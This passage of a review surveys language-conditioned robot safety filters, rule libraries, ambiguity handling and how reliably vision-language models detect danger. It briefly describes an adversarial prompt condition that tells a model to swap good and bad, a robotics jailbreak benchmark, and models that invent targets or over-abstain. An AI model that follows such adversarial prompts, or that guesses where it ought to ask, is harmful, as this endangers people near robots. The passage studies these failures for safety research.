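The form allows three classes of constraint. Spatial exclusion keeps the robot out of a place, out from under an object, or a set distance away from an object. Kinematic modulation limits the robot's speed or turning, either everywhere or near something. Abstract intent covers vague requests such as "be extra careful near stairs", which the language model has to translate into distances and speeds.

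The robot then has to find the desk, using two image models. CLIPSeg can find almost anything from a description but outlines it only roughly, so the software also uses Mask2Former, which draws accurate outlines but doesn't match them to the description. The software keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough one, adds depth readings to build a 3D model of the desk, and flattens that model onto the floor plan. The robot's ordinary map comes from a laser scanner that measures only one horizontal slice of the room, so it shows a desk as a pair of legs with a gap between them. In the flattened model, the desktop covers that gap, which allows the robot to follow a constraint about the space under the desk.

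Each form becomes a function ℓ of the robot's state x, and a state is in the failure set if

ℓ(x) − buffer ≤ 0

The function depends on the class:

- **Spatial exclusion:** ℓ is the distance from the robot to the object's outline on the floor plan, and is negative inside the outline.
- **Kinematic modulation:** ℓ = min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω), where v is the robot's speed and ω its rate of turning.
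- **Abstract intent:** ℓ = max(distance, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)).

With the max, a state is a failure only if the robot is both in the wrong place and moving too fast. Suppose the limit on the carpet is 0.3 m/s and the robot is going straight. If it is moving at 0.5 m/s and is 0.2 metres inside the carpet's edge, ℓ = max(−0.2, −0.2) = −0.2, so the state is a failure. If it slows to 0.2 m/s there, ℓ rises to 0.1 and the state is allowed. If it is moving at 0.5 m/s a metre away from the carpet, ℓ is 1, so this state is also allowed.

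The printed formula for speed limits contains no distance, so a speed limit that applies only on the carpet needs the combined form. The buffer is in metres, but the printed formulas subtract it from speeds as well as distances. With a buffer of 0.5, a robot near the stairs would have to travel more than 0.5 m/s below its speed limit. A working version presumably applies the buffer only to the distance.

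To check an action, the filter looks ahead over a short horizon of H steps and estimates

V = max over action sequences of min{ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_H)}

where ℓ is now the smallest margin across all the active rules and the ordinary obstacles. A latent safety filter learns a similar worst-case score in advance, but this filter estimates it afresh at every step, so a new rule takes effect as soon as the form and the outline are ready. It samples 50 action sequences at random, refines the best one in a second round and uses the result as the starting point for the next step. This takes about 2 milliseconds. A smoother version, which looks for the safe action closest to the planner's choice, takes about 10.

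The researchers tested the filter in simulated homes, gardens and halls, with perfect sensors and five runs for each rule. The table compares the filter with one that only avoids obstacles.

| Kind of rule | Runs | Obeyed the rule | Obeyed it with obstacle avoidance only | Timed out with the language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area | 20 | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 80% | 8% |
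| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Slow down near or on something | 30 | 93% | 17% | 3% |
| Two rules together | 15 | 93% | 33% | 20% |
| Vague intent | 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The filter rarely broke a rule, and most of its failures were timeouts. The second row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the robot avoided going under the object in 80% of runs even without the rule. The vague sentences were "be extra careful near stairs" and a remark that fruit can fall from the trees. The robot obeyed both, but in four of ten runs it did not reach its goal in time. The map method by Santos and colleagues, again with the newer filter, obeyed 70% of the keep-out rules and timed out in 45% of those runs because it marked too large an area. It cannot represent a speed limit.

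GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight. It never filled in the form incorrectly, which is encouraging, but the test used only 12 sentences, each tried five times, and the researchers had chosen them to suit the template.

Given the sentence about the standing desk, the robot in the office drove around the desk to the goal, even though its position estimates drifted and reflective screens disrupted its depth camera's readings. With obstacle avoidance alone, it tried to take the shorter route under the desk.

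### One learned filter for many sentences

The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* takes the sentence stating the constraint directly as input, without a form or a map. An encoder from π0.5 turns the sentence, two camera images and the arm's position into 2,048 numbers, which the filter uses to estimate whether the next action would lead to a failure. The same action can therefore be safe under one sentence and unsafe under another.

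In principle, a user could type in the sentence about the desk and the filter would apply it at once, but this filter has been trained only on robot arms at tables and sentences such as "avoid the milk box". During training, the simulator supplied the safety margin, which was the distance between the arm and the nearest named object minus 2 centimetres. An engineer still wrote the constraint as code, because the vision-language models the researchers tried were too unreliable to replace that code.

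The arm had to move a block to a goal in one task and wipe dirt off a table in another. Milk, wine and a book stood in the way, and the constraint sentence named one or two of them. The arm's ordinary controller did not take the sentence into account. Each version ran on the same 50 scenes per task.

| Version | Grabbing: hit a named object | Grabbing: block delivered | Wiping: hit a named object | Wiping: dirt removed |
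|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Filter with camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6.4% |
| Filter with exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 8.6% |

The image-based filter prevented a substantial share of the collisions in the grabbing task, but the arm still hit something it had been told to avoid in nearly half the scenes. In the wiping task, collisions fell from 42 scenes to 36, which could be chance, and the arm left almost all the dirt behind. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, since even when the filter had exact positions, the arm collided just as often when grabbing and also cleaned very little.

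Handling several sentences with one filter does not seem to be the main weakness either. With a separate image-based filter trained for each object and combined as needed, the robot hit a named object in 56% of the grabbing scenes and 58% of the wiping scenes, which was worse than the single filter on one task and better on the other.

A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, regardless of the sentence it is given. To test for this, the researchers put two objects in each scene and named only one in the sentence. They steered the arm toward the named object in one run and toward the other object in the next, then repeated the test with objects that were not in the filter's training data, such as a moka pot.

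| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Grabbing, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

The sentence clearly changed what the filter allowed when the objects were familiar. In the grabbing task, the gap between the forbidden object and the harmless one shrank from 48 percentage points to 8 when the objects were new, so the filter barely distinguished them. A user who names an object outside the training set can't count on much protection.

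The recordings of failed runs show several causes. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle because the controller kept proposing the same path. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. The main camera does not measure depth, so it was hard for the filter to distinguish the arm touching an object from the arm passing in front of it.

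The tested version is also too slow. The arm needs a decision every 50 milliseconds, but this version took about 220, and the simulator was paused while it ran. A simpler version that executes the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds. It did about as well at grabbing and wiping but completed fewer block-stacking tasks.

### Choosing rules from a library

Users don't always think to state a safety constraint. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a library of written safety rules and selects the ones that apply before a planner decides what the robot should do. The planner, GPT-5.5, produces a list of simple steps such as "grasp the ball" and "put the ball in the pot".

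Choosing which rules apply is the hard part. A rule about keeping liquids away from electronics resembles any request to move a cup, but it matters only if there are electronics on the table, such as a laptop. A vision-language model therefore describes the scene in words, and a small network uses the task and the description to select the rules that apply from the library. The baseline was an ordinary text search that returned the same number of rules, ranked by similarity of meaning. The test used a library of 93 rules and 150 new combinations of task and scene, for each of which people had marked the rules that applied.

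| Method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Learned selection | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

The learned selection is better, but it still misses more than 60% of the rules that apply and chooses exactly the right set in only 4 of 150 cases. If the owner's sentence about the desk were in this library, the planner might never receive it. The experiment does not test giving the planner all 93 rules, which would easily fit in a current model's input.

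A second model, the Safety Inspector, checks the finished plan and can restore missing rules. On 390 plans from 30 new scenes, its best version made the right pass-or-fail decision 97.7% of the time. When it correctly failed a plan, its full correction matched the expected one 67.1% of the time. The system sends the robot only plans that pass, and it calls for human help after three failed attempts.

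The whole system performed worse than its inspector. It started with an untrained selector and inspector and worked through 50 scenes in batches of ten, learning from its corrections after each batch. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes per batch. These batches are too small to show whether the system was improving. On a real robot, the added rules led to sensible plans. For example, the robot moved a nearby pair of scissors into a pot before it picked up a roll of tape.

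### What each method can express and guarantee

| Method | What a person can inspect | Constraints it can express | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, by Santos and colleagues | The forbidden area on the floor plan | Places to avoid | The robot stays out of the marked area if its model of its own motion is right and the update finishes in time |
| Template, by Feng and colleagues | The completed form and the forbidden area | Places, distances, speeds and combinations of these | None |
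| Learned filter, in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | Its safety scores | In tests, objects to avoid or the next block to grasp | None |
| Rule library, by Wu and colleagues | The selected rules and the plan, in words | Rules that a planner can obey by changing its steps | None |

Even the map's guarantee covers less than a user might assume. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which discusses a planner that works from written instructions, notes that a correctness claim of this kind holds only relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the modelled actions. If OWLv2 marks the wrong desk, the filter keeps the robot away from that desk, and the robot may still approach the one the user meant.

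The best protection against misunderstandings is a translation that people can check. If the form lists "desk" when the owner meant only the standing desk, the owner can correct it before the robot moves. With the learned filter, the owner may not discover a misunderstanding until the arm knocks over the wine.

Feng and colleagues' filter has no formal guarantee because it samples actions at random and checks only a short way ahead. That is reasonable for a slow wheeled robot. Their simulated robot can stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s in half a second and less than 40 centimetres, so checking a short way ahead is usually enough. The method would be a poor choice for the arm tipping a kettle, which can't simply stop. They leave manipulation to later work.

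The template also has no field for time, so it can't express "don't go under the desk until I've moved the cable". Like the stop-sign rule, this constraint requires a memory of earlier events. Its developers suggest adding fields as language models improve, but each new field needs a corresponding formula.

A library can select the rules while a filter enforces them. Wu and colleagues note that their planner does not replace collision avoidance or control of the robot's movements. *LabGuard* (2026) connects the two levels by turning written laboratory rules into monitors that run while the robot operates. For example, a monitor blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach.

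### Vague sentences and missing objects

Suppose a robot is told to stay out from under "the standing desk," but the office has two. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous if missing or vague information forces the robot to guess dangerously or ask for clarification. With a prohibition, the robot can be cautious and stay out from under both desks. Most tasks have no such default, since a robot asked for one cup can't sensibly fetch two. But if the forbidden area blocks the only route, this caution can keep the robot from finishing in time, as the timeouts show.

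GPT-4o can request clarification before it fills in the form, but its input is only the sentence, a description of the robot's abilities and some examples. It can detect that a sentence is vague, but not that there are two desks.

If the camera finds no standing desk, the map and the template both produce an empty forbidden area. This is right if the office has no such desk but dangerous if the detector missed one, and the robot behaves the same way in both cases. The template filter at least keeps the rule on its list, so it can still mark a desk that comes into view later. A simple improvement would be to tell the user the robot has not found the object yet.

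The learned filter is less predictable. In a block-stacking test, the sentence specified a cube of a certain colour, but the only block of that colour was a cylinder. The filter guided the arm to the right blocks in the right order in 64% of runs, compared with 72% when the sentence named the correct shape. The researchers point out that whether the filter should accept the nearest match or refuse depends on what the user meant. For a prohibition, wrongly accepting the nearest match is usually safer than wrongly refusing.

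Vision-language models that plan for robots also tend to guess. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models 6,069 instructions that they should not have carried out as stated, each with a photograph of the scene. The models held back in 41.3% of cases when the instruction named an object that was not there, but in only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 most often failed by picking one of the possible targets without asking, and in 430 cases it invented a target. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to hold back.

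Telling the models they could abstain, and giving examples, raised the abstention rate for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result does not show how often the same prompt would stop the robot from carrying out a clear request.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes it, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The default costs are 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking a question about an unsafe one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question.

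Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. If the instruction is instead 10% likely to be ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for carrying it out and 0.9 for asking, so the robot carries it out.

In tests with three small language models, the method carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, but never significantly higher. All decisions used written descriptions of the scene, so the tests did not cover camera errors. Each decision took eleven calls to the model, compared with one for a direct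 prompt.

While the robot waits for an answer, it must not act on its guess. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the part of the system that resolves ambiguous requests can inspect the scene or question the user but has no access to the motors. That is enough for an arm at rest, but a robot already moving toward two desks must also slow down or treat both as forbidden until the user replies.

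## How reliably vision-language models recognise danger

Most of the methods above need a person to define or label what is unsafe. A vision-language model (VLM) could in principle do this instead, as one already does in ShieldVLA, because it can judge a camera image against a rule stated in words.

How reliably vision-language models recognise danger depends on the task. A model labelling a finished recording has to detect a failure that has already happened, but it has to predict the failure if it is to warn a robot in time to brake. Both tasks also require knowing which situations people consider unsafe. Models have so far done best at this, at least when the situation is described in words.

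### Seeing that a failure has happened

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* provides the most direct test of whether a VLM can supply the failure labels that such a filter needs for training. It uses 5,000 recorded runs of a simulated arm moving groceries around a table, with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a black book in the way. The arm's policy, π0.5, was not given the rule about what to avoid, and 88.6% of the runs contain at least one violation. The simulator logged every contact, which provided the correct label for each frame.

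Eleven models received 250 frames that showed a failure and 250 that didn't. Each query contained two views of the same moment, one from a fixed camera and one from the arm's wrist, and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". A frame counted as a failure if the arm touched the named object, directly or through something it was holding or pushing, or if an object had toppled. The table shows six of the models.

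| Model | Correct overall | Failures caught | Harmless frames judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 109 of the 250 failures. Cosmos v3 Super classified every frame as harmless, which gave it a score of 50%. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected most failures but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless frames.

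For a safety filter, missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily, but its owner soon notices that the task has stalled. If the filter misses a failure, a wine bottle can fall without any error appearing in the robot's log. Missed failures also distort training. If the VLM regularly overlooks contact with the arm's elbow, a policy trained on its labels can learn to push objects aside with the elbow.

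A test in which half the frames show failures also understates the share of alarms that would be false in use. If one frame in 100 showed a failure and the error rates stayed the same, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would catch about 56 of the 100 failures in 10,000 frames and raise about 475 false alarms, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false.

The researchers suggest that VLMs may still be useful as weak annotators that provide rough labels for training a separate failure classifier. This could work if a VLM's misses are random, because the classifier can average over many similar frames. It would work less well if the VLM misses the same thing every time, such as contact on the far side of a bottle.

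Asking the models to compare images did not help either. The researchers showed them 500 pairs and asked which image in each pair was safer. Half the pairs contrasted a failure with a harmless frame. The rest required finer judgements, such as whether touching a bottle is less serious than knocking it over. GPT-5.5 did best, with 65.2% correct, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 got 57.8%. Five models scored exactly 50%, which is chance. Even a correct comparison doesn't establish whether either image shows a failure, which a filter has to determine.

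The models did poorly on short videos, even though a wobbling bottle is more obvious in motion. The researchers used 276 clips of ten frames, each covering about a second. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 again did best, judging 54.7% of the clips correctly and catching 37.6% of those that contained a failure. About 68% of the clips contained one, so a program that answered "failure" every time would have been right more often than any of the eleven models.

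Some of the errors start with misidentifying objects, before the model judges safety. When asked which object the gripper was holding, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right 74.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 46.0%. For the object nearest the gripper, the figures were 73.0% and 52.2%. A model that hasn't recognised that the gripper is holding a ketchup bottle is unlikely to notice when the bottle hits the wine.

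### Foreseeing a collision

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a VLM could warn of a collision before it happens, which a collision cost does not do. They added scores from the image-text matching model CLIP to PPO-Lagrangian training in MetaDrive. Every fourth step, CLIP compared a top-down picture of the traffic with four sentences about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle".

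The policy never received the picture. The safe-driving scores added a small bonus to the policy's reward, and the danger scores were used to update the multiplier, λ. The simulator's own collision cost stayed the same. The table shows how often an episode ended in what the researchers call a catastrophe, meaning a total cost above 100, which is four times the budget.

| MetaDrive setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
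|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

On Hard, nine of the ten runs with CLIP had fewer catastrophes than the matching runs without it. But when the researchers trained a second set of policies with CLIP and the same settings, the catastrophe rate on Hard differed from the first set's by 8.2 points. CLIP probably reduced catastrophes on Hard, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The researchers found no cause for the increase on Easy. In a different simulator, where a car had to reach a goal past puddles and a moving box, CLIP made no detectable difference.

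The harder MetaDrive settings have larger maps as well as heavier traffic, so the pattern across the three settings doesn't establish that CLIP helps in heavy traffic specifically. The exact wording of the sentences seems to have mattered little. With two generic sentences, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", the catastrophe rate on Hard was 22.2%, still well below the rate without CLIP.

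Some of the improvement on Hard may have come from the policies driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a total reward below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. This 23-point increase is larger than the 12-point fall in catastrophes. But average reward also improved, from −653 to −468, so the policies were not simply giving up reward for safety.

Inactivity was more obvious in a race-track simulator called FormulaOne. In the 1,000 test episodes, the car never completed even one of the track's seven stages. A low cost on that track mostly meant that the car had hardly moved. Across six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, although two of the methods account for much of this.

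Tetteh and Fleming also used the race track to check whether CLIP's scores warned of collisions. They took steps at which the car was touching nothing and recorded whether a collision followed within a set number of steps, from 1 to 40 (1.6 seconds). They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random step soon followed by a collision has a higher score than a random step that was not. A useful danger score would have an AUC well above 0.5.

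The danger scores had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.46, so they tended to be lower before a collision. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.61. The danger scores also correlated almost equally with collisions ten steps in the past and twenty steps ahead, which suggests that they reflected the general situation rather than an approaching crash.

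The safe-driving scores were also lower before collisions, with AUCs from 0.15 to 0.47. A fall in those scores could in principle serve as a warning, but the effect was weaker after the researchers adjusted for differences between episodes, with AUCs from 0.32 to 0.47. Part of the fall therefore reflects the difference between crash-prone and quiet episodes, which doesn't help a car decide when to brake.

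CLIP was better at recognising a collision in progress. A measure based on the gap between CLIP's two kinds of score had an AUC of 0.78 for detecting current contact, although the researchers calculated this AUC on the same frames used to fit the measure. They did not test for advance warning in MetaDrive, so the improvement on Hard remains unexplained.

### How averaging discards a warning

Even with perfect danger scores, λ could not have indicated when a crash was imminent, because each update to λ uses a single average over the episodes in a batch of 20,000 steps. If the score is 1 for ten steps of a 1,000-step episode and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.01 whether those ten steps come just before the crash, when the car could still brake, or just after it.

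The danger scores also had very little weight. The update subtracts 0.5 from their average and multiplies the result by 0.01. On the race track the average was 0.624, so the scores added 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124 to the measured excess cost, which has the same effect as lowering the budget from 25 to 24.99876. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, they could never change the effective budget by more than 0.005.

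Any real effect of CLIP in MetaDrive must therefore have come almost entirely from the reward bonus. A fairer test of foresight would give each step its own cost, as Gelo and colleagues did when they spread a supervisor's stop over the preceding steps. That would preserve timing information, but these scores contained little of it.

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may be better at predicting danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested several newer models on ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of physical safety. One part has 287 computer-generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, of which 94 show a realistic injury. The models had to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

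Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second in 56% of the videos. An early answer leaves the robot time to act, but a late one can cause a collision. If the car in the wall example brakes 0.75 seconds too late, it has only 2.5 of the 10 metres it needs to stop and hits the wall at about 8.7 m/s.

The question also asks when someone could have prevented an injury, so a model can work backward from the accident in the video, but a robot has to decide before the accident. The researchers removed videos for which raters gave widely different times, which probably left the clearer cases.

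### Knowing what people consider unsafe

The original ASIMOV benchmark tests common-sense knowledge about danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the many everyday constraints that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

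One benchmark bases some of its questions on injury reports from US emergency departments. Others use photographs from homes and offices to which an image generator has added a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. A third group poses ethical dilemmas. The model receives a situation and an instruction, classifies the instruction as undesirable or not, and scores a point if its answer matches people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched 83.6% of the time overall and about 90% of the time on the injury questions.

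The researchers then put a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, at the start of the model's prompt and asked it whether an instruction broke these rules. A language model wrote many of the rules from images of hazards. For the chainsaw, it wrote that the robot must never point the saw at a living being while it is running.

The language model improves a rule by generating a case in which following it would be wrong, rewriting the rule to cover that case, and repeating. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law allows for minimising harm.

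The best of 339 constitutions scored 84.3%, averaged over two conditions. In the ordinary condition, the model simply answers the question. In the adversarial condition, the prompt includes an instruction to swap good and bad but still follow the constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary condition | Adversarial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
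| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the ordinary condition, a constitution added at most about five points, and a two-line constitution did as well as one the length of a short novel. The long constitutions helped mainly in the adversarial condition. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because specific rules leave less to the model's own judgement. A rule against leaving a fenced area, for example, means the same thing whether the model's values are good or bad. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question and had no rules to apply.

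Written rules can also cause false alarms. In a live demonstration over video, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit a constitution before using it, and that no constitution can cover every case.

Jindal and colleagues found that newer models identified danger well in text but less well elsewhere. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options in 92.3% of written scenarios, on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. On videos, accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The written scenarios and the videos cover different accidents, but gaps this large suggest that these models often fail to recognise dangers in videos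 that they could identify in text.

The models also struggled to apply a robot's physical limits. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, a model receives a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and has to point to the objects the robot can handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the limit. The most common errors involved the shape and type of the gripper.

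Google has since extended the benchmark. ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for clarification when it should. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, introduced in November, tests resistance to prompts designed to get around a robot's safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A model that resists all such prompts can still fail to notice a physical danger, such as a falling bottle.

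### Weak models and weak set-ups

Some of the poor results in the eleven-model test may come from how the researchers ran it. They stored the videos at 256 by 256 pixels, which can make light contact hard to see. They don't report how well people do on the same images, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures were visible. They also told the models to count visible movement of a named object as a failure, while the correct answers depended only on contact and toppling.

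The reply format may also have hurt some models' performance. It required the label before a short explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to choose its answer first. Jindal and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning reduced violations of the robot's limits, especially for smaller models. This matters because robots often need small, fast models that can run on board.

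Training can also help. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier version of Gemini Robotics-ER on 200 labelled images. Each training example listed every object in the image, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and then gave the answer. The fine-tuned model broke the limits less often than any other they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. At least for this task, developers can correct part of the weakness with very little data.

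Better recognition would also make filters more useful. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out which areas a four-legged robot should avoid and then keeps the robot out of them. When CORE set the right boundary, the robot stayed behind it. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

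The figures for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 may already be out of date. Google released its successor in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the new model as a step change in video understanding, where the older model did badly. But a developer's general claims about safety are a poor guide to whether a model can detect failures. Google called ER 1.6 its safest robotics model to date because it complied better with safety policies on adversarial spatial reasoning tasks. In the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 1.6 for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.
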